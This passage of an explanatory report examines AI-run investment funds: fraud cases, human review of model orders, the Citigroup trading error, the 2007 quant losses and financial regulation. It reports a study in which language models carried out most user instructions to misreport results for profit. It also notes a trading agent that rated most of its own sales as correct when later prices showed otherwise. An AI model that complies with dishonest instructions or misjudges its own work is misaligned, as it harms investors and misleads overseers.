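In cases like these, the claim to use AI draws investors into an ordinary fraud. Delphia was a real adviser with real portfolios, so its clients had more trouble spotting the lie. An investor could ask such a firm for the complete record of one past trade, including the model's version, the data it received, its output and the resulting order. A firm with a real system should be able to produce this within a day, though it may want a confidentiality agreement first.

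### Do people cheat more through a machine?

Someone who misuses a fund's software can cause harm without carrying out the harmful act themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of delegation makes people less honest.

Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so there was a reason to report a six every time. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. An honest person therefore earned 35 cents, and the most anyone could get by lying was 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, and others gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them. The results were very similar in two studies with about 1,400 participants in total, one in which people had to delegate and one in which they could choose:

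| How people gave their instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No program; they reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute this to how wrong cheating feels to the person doing it. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly deny what they are doing, whereas turning a dial toward profit lets them leave the details to the machine.

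The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only one as honest. A participant who picked a setting at random would have been counted as honest 14 percent of the time, about the same as the actual result. The main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead, so the effect is unlikely to come only from the way they counted honesty.

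In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share among people who wrote rules. There was no clear sign that people asked for more cheating from the model than from the human, though they asked for slightly more in a version of the experiment about tax evasion. Vague controls like the dial therefore seem to matter more than whether the helper is a machine.

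Across the two tasks, the human helpers carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while the four language models carried out about 60 to 95 percent. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating the most, and general reminders about honesty did much less for most of them. The newest of these models date from 2024, so current ones may refuse more often.

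Other experiments suggest that delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* studied a game in which a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss, and found that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents. People in that game benefit from committing themselves in advance, whereas a participant in the die-roll task gains only by lying.

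These results are hard to apply directly to fund managers. The participants could gain 25 cents at most, had no career to lose, and faced no auditor. A manager can gain millions but can also go to prison. The people in the enforcement cases also mostly didn't rely on vague instructions. Velissaris typed in false numbers, and Schwab chose an exact percentage of cash. Their methods are closer to writing rules, which produced the least cheating of the three ways to instruct a program.

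Setting a target for an optimiser is more like using the dial. A manager who tells a system to maximise this year's performance fee doesn't have to ask it to sell insurance against a crash, or even think about whether it will.

The results on compliance may matter more for funds run by agents. A dishonest manager at a traditional firm often needs help from analysts, programmers and risk staff, any of whom can refuse or report the manager. A firm with ten people and thousands of agents has far fewer employees who might object. However, instructions given to agents leave a written record, unlike a spoken request to a colleague.

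### Control, gain and concealment compared

The table compares the five main cases. The entries for Two Sigma's modeler include allegations against Wu that prosecutors haven't proved.

| Who | What they controlled | What they gained | What others couldn't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Sigma's modeler | Parameters of 14 models | Up to about $20 million in extra pay | That the models had started copying others after approval |
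| BlueCrest's executives | Which fund each trader worked for | Better traders for a fund in which they held up to $1.79 billion | How many traders had moved, and how much money the program managed |
| Schwab's managers | The share of cash in each portfolio | Interest income for the firm | The firm's analysis of what the cash cost clients |
| Infinity Q's founder | The model that priced the swaps | More than $26 million | The true value of contracts with no public price |
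| Delphia's managers | The firm's advertising | Clients attracted by the claims | That the advertised AI didn't exist |

The modeler at Two Sigma had the narrowest control and was caught soonest, after about 21 months. The conduct at BlueCrest, Schwab and Infinity Q lasted three and a half to four and a half years, and Delphia's claims lasted about as long. One likely reason for the difference is that Two Sigma was paying for forecasts it wasn't getting, so its managers had an interest in finding out. At the other firms, the managers or the firm itself benefited, and the employees best placed to notice worked for them. Five cases are too few to prove this, and they exclude anyone who was never caught.

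If managers benefit from the deception, an outside check works only when the outsider gets information that the managers can't edit. BlueCrest had independent directors and Infinity Q had an auditor, but both relied on what the firms gave them. Infinity Q's auditor could have asked the banks on the other side of the swaps for their copies of the contracts. BlueCrest's directors could have asked its administrator or brokers for a list of who was trading the fund's money, which would have included "RMT".

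## Does a person who approves or overrides the AI make the fund safer?

Directors and auditors check a fund from outside, often months after the trades. Firms trying to reassure investors more often point to someone inside who approves orders before they go out or can override the model. How much safer this person makes the fund depends on what information they have that the software lacks, how many decisions they face, and how they react when the model loses money.

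### What a person can add

A person can know about events that are missing from the model's data. Suppose that on Monday morning the example fund's model generates an order to buy $2 million of a drug company's shares because they look cheap. The company's main factory burned down on Sunday, but the fund's news supplier won't send the story until the afternoon. A manager who heard about the fire on the radio can hold the order back.

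People can also catch absurd orders. Nobody needs training in finance to question a forecast like the 182 percent in the AEGON example.

The person who approves an order can also be held accountable for it. Trustees can ask them to explain the decision, and they could lose their job if it was careless. But this accountability makes the fund safer only if they had the time and information to reject the order. Otherwise they take the blame for losses they couldn't have prevented.

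These advantages don't make people better at ordinary forecasting. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10 percent on average. The studies covered health and behaviour, so the result may not hold for share prices. Still, a manager who rejects a trade only because they disagree with the forecast may well make the fund's results worse.

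A reviewer therefore has to catch enough mistakes to make up for the profit lost on good orders they reject. Suppose a fund sends 240 orders a day. Good orders earn $500 each on average, and an order with a mistake costs $20,000. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 12 good orders a day, the fund gives up $6,000. To recover that, the reviewer has to catch at least three mistakes every ten days. If they notice half of all mistakes, approval pays off only when at least one order in 400 contains a mistake.

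A reviewer can also be useful without raising returns. Feng and colleagues report that Steward's risk manager agent rejected 4 of 90 plans and made 146 smaller changes. In their simulation, the plans' volatility was 15.0 percent before its changes and 11.9 percent after, while their return was 11.6 percent before and 12.2 percent after. A person might not do as well, since this reviewer is a language model that doesn't get bored, and the test lasted only five months.

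### Why reviewers stop looking

At two minutes a trade, one reviewer can check 240 trades in eight hours without a break. That is plenty for Poesis, which makes slightly more than one trade a week. A fund that makes 2,400 trades a day would need ten reviewers, and a single reviewer would have 12 seconds for each trade. Even two minutes is only enough to compare the order with the current holding and glance at the headlines, not to redo the forecast.

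Mistakes are harder for a reviewer to catch when they are rare. If one order in 10,000 is wrong, a reviewer who checks 240 a day will see a wrong one about every 42 working days. Approving every order is correct the rest of the time, which very likely encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) points out that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it. A manager who used to research 30 companies may now watch a queue of orders. Researchers judge such changes partly by their effects on mental workload, complacency, skill and situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next).

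In a fund, situation awareness includes knowing which holdings would lose money together. Suppose a reviewer approves 30 purchases in a week, each worth 0.5 percent of the fund. Each looks reasonable, but all 30 companies depend on falling interest rates, so the reviewer has approved betting 15 percent of the fund on rates falling. A manager who had picked the shares would probably know this. A committee that reads only the board memo from Ang and colleagues' pipeline sees even less of the individual decisions than the reviewer does.

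Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades, and a human-factors standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns that automation can lead to distraction, boredom and complacency. The standard recommends automating a task only if this improves performance without reducing people's involvement or situation awareness. A fund that replaces its analysts with agents can hardly meet that condition, because it does so to reduce people's involvement.

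People may also lose the skills they need to question the model. CFA Institute's *AI in Investment Management* (2025) cites a Wharton study in which students with AI tutors did better at first but struggled once they lost that help. The post, an opinion piece, recommends occasional "AI-free" exercises, such as valuing a company by hand. It doesn't test whether the exercises work, but they are inexpensive.

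### Why people abandon good models

People can also trust a model too little. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and studied it in five experiments with 2,367 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer and used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real former students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before choosing between the model's predictions and their own, one group saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, and another made 15 predictions and saw how accurate they were. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

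Each participant then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned a dollar for every prediction within five percentiles of the truth, so it made sense to choose the more accurate forecaster. The model was more accurate than the people in all five experiments. Yet Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who had seen it make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

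This is a serious problem for a fund, because even a good trading model is often wrong. If 52 percent of its trades make money, a manager who reviews 100 of them will see about 48 failures.

By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Both sets of results can hold, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against the model after seeing its errors. A fund could suffer from both tendencies if its managers approve everything while the model makes money, then drop it after a bad quarter.

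It is hard to say how strong either effect is among professionals. Participants in the admissions experiment could earn at most $10 from their predictions. A fund manager has more experience with models that make mistakes, but could also lose their job if clients leave.

Giving people a little control may help them keep using a good model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. A fund could let its manager move the weights of up to ten shares by half a percentage point each. If all ten shares then did 10 percent worse than the alternatives, the changes would cost 0.5 percent of the fund. That loss could be worth accepting if it keeps the manager from switching the model off at the wrong moment.

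### Citigroup's 711 warnings

In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London approved an order more than 7,000 times too large, despite 711 warnings. Although a person had entered the order, the trader then had the same task as someone who approves an AI's orders, which was to look at a screen and decide whether to continue.

According to the FCA, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of an index. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of orders to sell 349 different stocks, worth $444 billion in total.

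The trader did check the total, but a data feed was down and the system had replaced the missing index price with −1. It multiplied this by the 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

Next, a window listed all 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines. The full list was 40 screens long. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large UK banks and investment firms, counted 65 hard blocks. The other 646 warnings were soft, and the trader could override them all with one click. One soft warning was about the basket's total value, but it didn't include a figure because of the missing data. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down. A final window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

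The basket was smaller by then because the hard blocks had already removed some of the orders:

| What happened to the $444 billion | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped it before the trader's final confirmation | $248 billion |
| The trader stopped it when asked to confirm | None |
| The trading system rejected it on arrival | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | $163 billion |
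| The trader cancelled it while it was still active | About $25 billion |
| The market bought it | $1.4 billion |

Within five minutes, a broad index of European shares was just over 4 percent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and later paid the two regulators a total of £61.6 million in penalties.

The people monitoring for such errors didn't stop this one. The usual monitoring team was short-staffed because of planned leave, so another desk was covering for it. That desk was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and didn't pass on 284 alerts about the orders that were contributing to the fall. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

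The trader found the mistake by checking a separate system that measured the desk's overall risk. It showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, when the trader expected a bet of more than $1 billion on rising prices. This suggests that a human check works better when the person sees a figure calculated separately from the order form. An AI fund could use the broker's record of its holdings to show the reviewer how an order would change the whole portfolio, instead of repeating the numbers the agent submitted.

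Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The limit would have stopped the entire order, but the firm did not install it in London until 11 days after the error.

Another limit was too loose. It suspended trading in a share after its price moved 5 percent. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, staff raised the threshold to 15 percent and didn't review it again until after the error. The CFA Institute post on AI trading calls this kind of change "governance drift" and warns that firms widen limits to reduce overrides and then never tighten them.

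### When should people shut a strategy down?

A person who can override individual trades can usually stop the whole strategy too, but it takes a long time to tell from returns whether they should. Suppose a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 1, with an average return 10 percentage points above the risk-free rate and a volatility of 10 percent. That is a very good strategy, but if its annual returns follow a bell curve, it still earns less than the risk-free rate in about 16 percent of years.

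Telling this strategy apart from a worthless one takes about four years. The usual measure is the *t*-statistic, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the uncertainty in that average. By the same rule as for backtests, its average value after *T* years is:

*t* = Sharpe ratio × √*T*

Researchers commonly look for a *t*-statistic of at least 2, which a worthless strategy reaches by luck about one time in 44. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years of returns to have an even chance of reaching that threshold, and one with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16. The chance is only even because luck is as likely to lower the measured *t*-statistic as to raise it.

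A stop rule therefore has to balance false alarms against losses. The table shows how often three possible rules would close the good strategy and a worthless one with the same volatility. Each rule checks the return once a year.

| Close the strategy if a year's return is | Good strategy closed within 5 years | Worthless strategy closed within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Below the risk-free rate | 58% | 97% |
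| More than 5 points below it | 29% | 84% |
| More than 10 points below it | 11% | 58% |

The strictest rule would close most good strategies within five years. For a $100 million fund, closing a good strategy would cost an expected $10 million a year. Keeping a worthless one would cost only fees and trading costs on average, perhaps $1 million a year, so the loosest rule looks best if every strategy is either good or worthless.

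But a strategy can also become worse than worthless, for example because competitors have learned to trade against it. If its average return falls to 10 percentage points below the risk-free rate, the loosest rule has a 50 percent chance of closing it each year. The rule takes two years on average to close the strategy, and the delay costs about $20 million.

It therefore makes sense to look for evidence other than returns. At AXA Rosenberg, a one-day test of the risk control would have revealed a fault that two years of poor returns did not. A fund can set rules that are lenient about poor returns but strict about signs that the software is broken.

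People should write both rules before losses start. Otherwise, a manager who has just watched the model fail will choose the threshold when algorithm aversion is probably strongest. A written rule also gives an investment manager and its client something to cite in a legal dispute, such as the one between Tyndaris and its client over an AI-run account.

### One week in August 2007

Yearly rules don't help when a fund loses a quarter of its money in three days. In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable computer-driven hedge funds reported losses of 5 to 30 percent for the month to date. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) reconstructs the crucial week by simulating a simple strategy on thousands of US shares. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets the same amount against shares that did better.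 Because the two sides are equal, a general rise or fall in the market should have little effect.

The strategy lost 6.85 percent from Tuesday to Thursday and gained 5.92 percent on Friday. Over the week it lost only 0.43 percent, so an investor who checked the account weekly might not have noticed the swing.

But many funds had borrowed heavily, which turned a few bad days into a crisis. The strategy's average daily return had fallen from 0.57 percent in 1998 to 0.13 percent in 2007, so a fund needed leverage of almost nine to one to earn what it used to. At eight-to-one leverage, the simulated strategy lost about a quarter of its money by Thursday evening, then gained 23.67 percent on Friday.

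Khandani and Lo's daily returns make it possible to compare different decisions. Suppose a fund starts the week with $100 million and resets its leverage to eight to one every evening. Ignoring the cost of selling, it would end the week with:

| Decision | Value on Friday evening |
|---|---|
| Stop on Tuesday evening | $97.3 million |
| Stop on Wednesday evening | $86.3 million |
| Stop on Thursday evening | $76.4 million |
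| Don't stop | $94.5 million |

The best day to stop the strategy would have been Tuesday, and the worst would have been Thursday. But Tuesday's loss was only 4.6 percent, and a rule that stopped trading after a loss that size would cause many false alarms. By Thursday the three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's 2006 volatility, so a manager could reasonably have concluded that the model no longer worked.

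Khandani and Lo think the cause was instead a large fund or trading desk that had to sell a similar portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on loans. In their account, its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own positions, which caused further losses. Khandani and Lo call these cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

Their later paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007? Evidence from factors and transactions data*, finds two bursts of such selling. One lasted from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and the other from the market open until 1 p.m. on 6 August, the day before the heavy losses began.

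This is the best example here of how a person could have helped. Khandani and Lo write that some people in the industry knew what had happened. A manager who heard that a rival was being forced to sell had a reason to wait that wasn't in the model's price data. Many managers cut their positions anyway, by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits.

For a heavily indebted fund, the decision months earlier about how much to borrow probably mattered more than anyone's judgement on Thursday evening. Without the extra borrowing, the fund could have waited out a temporary loss of 6.85 percent.

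The reconstruction is a simulation. Khandani and Lo didn't have the funds' own records, and they call their explanation tentative. Friday's recovery also doesn't mean that waiting is generally right, because the next strategy that loses a quarter of its money in three days may really be broken.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence is most direct for automatic stops, especially against mistaken orders. At Citigroup, they held back 94 percent of the mistaken basket without relying on anyone to read a warning. They also worked in Feng and colleagues' simulations, where Steward's coded rules lowered the worst drawdown for all 50 random ways of choosing shares.

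Of the 438 completed trades in Steward's trial, 132 ended automatically when the price reached a preset stop, and the other 306 ended when an agent decided to sell. If the account had kept the shares, those sold at a stop would have earned it another $700, and those the agents chose to sell would have earned another $19,900. The comparison isn't a fair one, because the two groups contained different shares and the market was rising, and a language model rather than a person made the decisions. Still, the result gives little reason to think that discretion improves on a simple rule for selling.

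Automatic stops are less reliable against market losses. Khandani and Lo list stop-loss rules among the causes of the further losses in August 2007, because many funds sold similar shares at once. A fund should therefore set a firm limit on order size, but think harder before adopting a rule that sells everything after a bad day.

Approving only exceptions makes the workload manageable. If a fund sends 2,400 orders a day and software flags the most unusual 2 percent, one reviewer has 48 orders to check and can spend ten minutes on each. Citigroup's experience supports having fewer warnings, though it isn't a test of this remedy. The PRA also describes an earlier error at the firm in 2018, when a monitoring screen didn't rank alerts by size. Staff worked through them in sequence and noticed too late that an exchange had rejected half of a large paired order, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

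This approach can miss a serious error that produces ordinary-looking orders, as AXA Rosenberg's did, so the reviewer should also see a random sample of unflagged orders. To test the reviewer, a firm could add one deliberately wrong order to the queue each week and block it from reaching the market. If the reviewer catches only 30 of 50 in a year, the firm knows that its human check misses many errors.

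Recording a reason for each decision helps only if someone compares it with the result. Steward's agents recorded their reasons in detail, and the agent that reviewed each day's trading rated 134 of 163 sales as correct, but the sales looked much worse when judged by later prices. To check human overrides, a fund can keep a simulated portfolio that follows the model without changes and compare its results with those of the real one.

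This comparison can take years. Suppose overrides save the fund $20,000 each on average, but individual results typically differ from that average by $100,000. The fund would need about 100 overrides to reach a *t*-statistic of 2, which would take ten years at ten overrides a year. Until then, the written reasons are mainly useful for finding patterns, such as a manager who overrides the model only after losses. The CFA Institute post also advises committees to review where overrides have occurred, but it presents no data on whether this helps.

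The case for a reviewer who isn't paid on the fund's results rests mostly on what happened without one at JPMorgan and BlueCrest. Those cases show why a reviewer's pay matters, but not how much an independent reviewer would have helped. A reviewer on a fixed salary also has a reason to reject too many orders, because they get no credit for good trades but take the blame for bad ones. Tying part of their pay to how well they tell planted mistakes from good orders would reduce that problem.

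Similar evidence supports rehearsing shutdowns. Knight's engineers increased the firm's losses by removing working code. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the basket, and about three and a half minutes passed between the first look at the risk system and the cancellation. If the orders filled at an even pace, Citigroup sold about $350 million of shares in that time. UK rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once, but staff still have to know how to do it under pressure.

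A useful rehearsal would run on a copy of the live system and include the holdings that remain after the orders stop. Staff should also practise cutting positions partially, because this costs less if they have misjudged the cause of the losses. In the simulated week of August 2007, halving the positions on Wednesday evening would have left the fund with $91.0 million on Friday, $4.7 million more than stopping completely and $3.5 million less than doing nothing.

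## Who answers when the fund goes wrong, and what controls does the law require?

Investors can lose millions if staff react too slowly to a failing model, but an adviser has to compensate them only if it broke a duty, such as a promise in the contract or a legal requirement to take care. Software can't owe a duty, so responsibility falls on the people and firms that built, chose and supervised it.

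### What a US adviser owes its clients

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an adviser is a fiduciary, which means it may not put its own interests ahead of its client's. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides this obligation into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. Both apply equally to robo-advisers.

An adviser's duty of care requires advice that serves the client's best interest, a reasonable effort to get good terms on trades, and monitoring for as long as the relationship calls for it. The adviser must first understand what the client wants. For an institution, that generally means understanding the mandate. The adviser must ask a private client about finances, experience and goals, and ask again when something important changes, such as retirement. A robo-adviser can collect the answers through a questionnaire,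 but a person has to decide which questions to include and how often to repeat them.

The adviser must also investigate enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. An adviser whose model buys shares based on misdated company accounts could break this duty without bad intent.

Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully and fairly, so that the client can give informed consent. US law therefore allows a firm to earn interest on its clients' cash, as Schwab did, if it explains the arrangement properly. Someone at the firm must first recognise the conflict, which is hard if it is one line in an optimiser's list of permitted funds.

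A contract can narrow these duties but not remove them. The example fund's adviser could agree to manage only large US shares, and would then have no duty to advise on bonds. It could not have the client waive all conflicts of interest in advance. The SEC also sees few, if any, circumstances in which an adviser may use a contract to suggest that a private client has given up legal rights that can't be waived. For institutional clients, whether an adviser may do this depends on the facts. A clause like "the adviser is not responsible for decisions made by AI" would therefore be risky for the adviser, especially with private clients.

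The SEC can bring a case for carelessness under section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act, without showing the guilty state of mind that section 206(1) requires. An adviser can therefore face penalties for carelessly using a model it sincerely believed in.

Clients have much weaker rights under the Investment Advisers Act than the SEC does. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a client can sue to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and get back the fees, but can't use the Act to recover investment losses. A client who paid $500,000 in fees and lost $10 million would have to seek the $10 million under the contract or state law, or hope that the SEC obtains money for investors.

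### The compliance rule and the Two Sigma order

SEC rule 206(4)-7, *Compliance procedures and practices* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a registered adviser to adopt and carry out written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Act. The adviser must review these policies at least once a year and name an individual as chief compliance officer to administer them. The rule doesn't mention models, but the officer must be a person, so a firm could use an AI agent to draft its annual review but couldn't appoint the agent as chief compliance officer.

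The rule applies only to advisers that are registered or required to be. Many managers of private funds with less than $150 million in US assets are exempt from registration. If the example fund were private and its adviser ran nothing else, the adviser would still owe the duties of care and loyalty but wouldn't have to follow this rule.

The SEC applied both kinds of obligation to Two Sigma, which left its models' parameters open to unapproved changes for years after employees had warned about the problem. In the SEC's press release, reprinted by Mondo Visione, enforcement chief Sanjay Wadhwa criticised the firm for not responding reasonably to a known weakness and for lacking reasonable policies to govern its models. He said an adviser must fix such weaknesses "promptly and fully" if they could substantially affect clients' returns.

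The case matters for any fund that runs on software because the SEC held Two Sigma responsible for deciding to leave the database open, even though its managers hadn't made the harmful changes and had allegedly been deceived about them. Wadhwa didn't specify how fast "promptly" is, but he said that "doing nothing for years is not the answer". Restricting access to a database takes days at most, so a firm has no good reason to leave one open while it spends a year building a better system.

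### The rule the SEC withdrew

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule aimed more directly at AI. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*, it sought to stop advisers and brokers from using predictive analytics to steer investors' behaviour for the firm's benefit. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise the effect of these conflicts of interest. Disclosure alone would not have been enough, so the rule could have forced a robo-adviser to change how much cash it held rather than just explain it.

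The proposal was broad enough to cover some uses of spreadsheets, according to Proskauer's *A "Super Intelligent" SEC Examination?* (2026). The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group quoted in 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, objected to its "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens".

The SEC withdrew its proposed rule on predictive data analytics in June 2025. In the notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the agency said it doesn't intend to issue a final version and that any future rule would need a new proposal. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Clears Unfinished Rulemakings from Regulatory Agenda* (2025) reports that the same notice also withdrew a 2022 proposal on advisers' outsourcing. The outsourcing proposal attracted less attention but may have been more relevant to agent-run funds,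 because it would have required advisers to vet and monitor outside firms that perform important parts of their service.

### What examiners look for in 2027

The SEC still inspects how advisers use AI, which its latest examination priorities call "super intelligence". National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026) traces the new name to an executive order and notes that the legal standards haven't changed. The SEC (2026) published the priorities on 23 October, three weeks into the fiscal year they cover.

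Examiners will check three things about a firm's AI:

- whether the firm describes it fairly and accurately;
- whether its operations and controls match what it told investors;
- whether the algorithms produce advice that fits clients' profiles or the stated strategy.

Delphia would have failed the check for accurate descriptions. The check on controls could matter more for agent-run funds that promise human approval of every trade, because an examiner could ask who approved a particular order.

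The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) tells firms what to expect but adds no obligations, since it states that staff documents of this kind have no legal force. In *Five Considerations for Advisers Implementing AI in Investment Decisions* (2026), the law firm Proskauer expects examiners to concentrate on the duty of care and ask whether the adviser understood, tested and supervised its tools. It suggests that the adviser's staff should be able to say more than "the model likes this stock", and should know what information the model uses, how to tell when it isn't working, and when to override it. It also recommends documenting changes to a model's data, uses or objectives.

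### What brokers have to check

A fund's orders usually reach an exchange through a broker, and US law places its most specific controls on that broker. SEC rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so. The broker's systems must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. The broker generally has to keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so it can't rely on the fund's software alone. People set the limits, and the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight Capital was the first firm the SEC penalised under it.

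The broker's limits protect the broker and the market, and they aren't designed around the fund's mandate. Suppose a broker lets the example fund place up to $50 million of orders a day. An agent that mistakenly spends $30 million on one company's shares, in many small orders, could pass every check at the broker and still buy three times what the fund's 10 percent limit allows. The adviser therefore needs its own checks, although the market access rule doesn't require it to have any.

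FINRA's 2026 oversight report for brokers, published in December 2025, lists several risks of AI agents, including that a long chain of automated reasoning can be hard to trace afterwards. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to log what agents do, and how to restrict their access. FINRA says the report creates no new requirements, but FINRA's binding rules on supervision apply whether a broker uses a person, its own software or a vendor's.

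### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

EU law is more specific about who must approve an algorithm. Article 17 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires firms engaged in algorithmic trading to test and monitor their systems, and Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out the details.

A person designated by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm before the firm launches or substantially updates it. Once a year, the firm's risk staff must assess and validate its algorithms and controls in a written report, which internal auditors check and senior management approves. The firm must also be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, using what traders call a kill switch. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. The regulation can't guarantee that anyone will react that fast, and Citigroup's monitoring teams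 took longer.

The meta agent in the 44-agent pipeline can make changes below a threshold by itself, and the authorisation rule comes close to solving that problem. A European trading firm would still have to decide which changes count as "substantial", but it could not let an agent approve a substantial change.

Many fund managers fall outside these rules. MiFID II binds investment firms that trade by algorithm, including those that manage separate accounts for clients, but it generally exempts the managers of investment funds unless they are direct members of a trading venue. So a fund that sends its orders through a broker may rely on a tested and monitored execution algorithm, while no equivalent rule covers the model that chose the shares. European hedge fund managers do have other obligations, such as the Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive's requirement to keep risk management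 separate from portfolio management. That separation would make it harder to repeat what JPMorgan's traders did with their VaR model.

Singh notes that the EU's AI Act treats certain financial uses of AI as high-risk and is phasing in requirements for transparency, human oversight and risk management. Those uses are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. Portfolio management isn't on the list, so the Act sets stricter rules for an AI that denies someone a $5,000 loan than for one that invests a pension plan's $5 billion. This is partly because the list focuses on harm to individuals' rights and access to services.

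### Named managers in the UK, reviewed answers in Hong Kong

The UK kept a version of the EU's algorithmic trading rules and combines them with personal responsibility for senior managers. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered asset managers since 2019, the most senior managers need approval from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. The FCA can penalise them personally if the firm breaks a rule in their area and they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has no separate role for AI, so responsibility generally falls to whoever runs the part of the business that uses it.

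AEGON named a manager who barely knew the fund. A UK firm would find this harder, because the person named would risk a fine and so have a strong reason to refuse. The system works less well when nobody can say what reasonable steps a manager must take. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised UK regulators for a wait-and-see approach to AI and asked the FCA for guidance on what those steps are by the end of the year.

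Existing rules don't guarantee good practice. The CFA Institute post on AI trading cites a 2025 FCA review that found outdated policies, unclear accountability and insufficient testing at algorithmic trading firms.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on language models in November 2024 that applies to all licensed firms, including fund managers. It makes senior management responsible for overseeing the models and treats investment advice, recommendations and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these uses, a person should check the model's output for accuracy before the client sees it. The circular was written mainly with advice to people in mind, so its requirements are less clear when an agent places a trade without giving advice.

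The table compares the main rules and guidance:

| Source of the requirement | Whom it binds | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| US duties of care and loyalty | All advisers | Whether the advice suits the client, and how to handle conflicts |
| US rule 206(4)-7 | Registered advisers | Who runs compliance, and whether the procedures still work |
| US rule 15c3-5 | Brokers with market access | Where to set order limits, and whether to certify the controls |
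| EU algorithmic trading rules | Trading firms and some portfolio managers | Whether to launch or substantially change an algorithm |
| UK senior managers regime | Fund managers, brokers and banks | Who is responsible for each area |
| Hong Kong circular on language models | Licensed firms, including fund managers | Whether the model's advice is accurate enough to give to a client |

These rules mostly deal with the design and supervision of the system, and none of them requires a person to approve each trade a fund makes.

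### Whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract?

Courts have had few chances to apply ordinary law to automated trading. The best-known judgment is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in February 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with fully automated software. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some passwords, which cut its own trading program off from outside price data. The exchange's order book emptied, and its software began closing customers' positions at whatever price was available. When the order book held too little information, B2C2's program used a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether (another cryptocurrency), while the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for roughly 3,092 bitcoin.

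Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine. The majority examined what the programmer knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades, and whether he had set the price to exploit someone else's mistake. It found that he had set the fallback price as a protection, not to exploit a mistake, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

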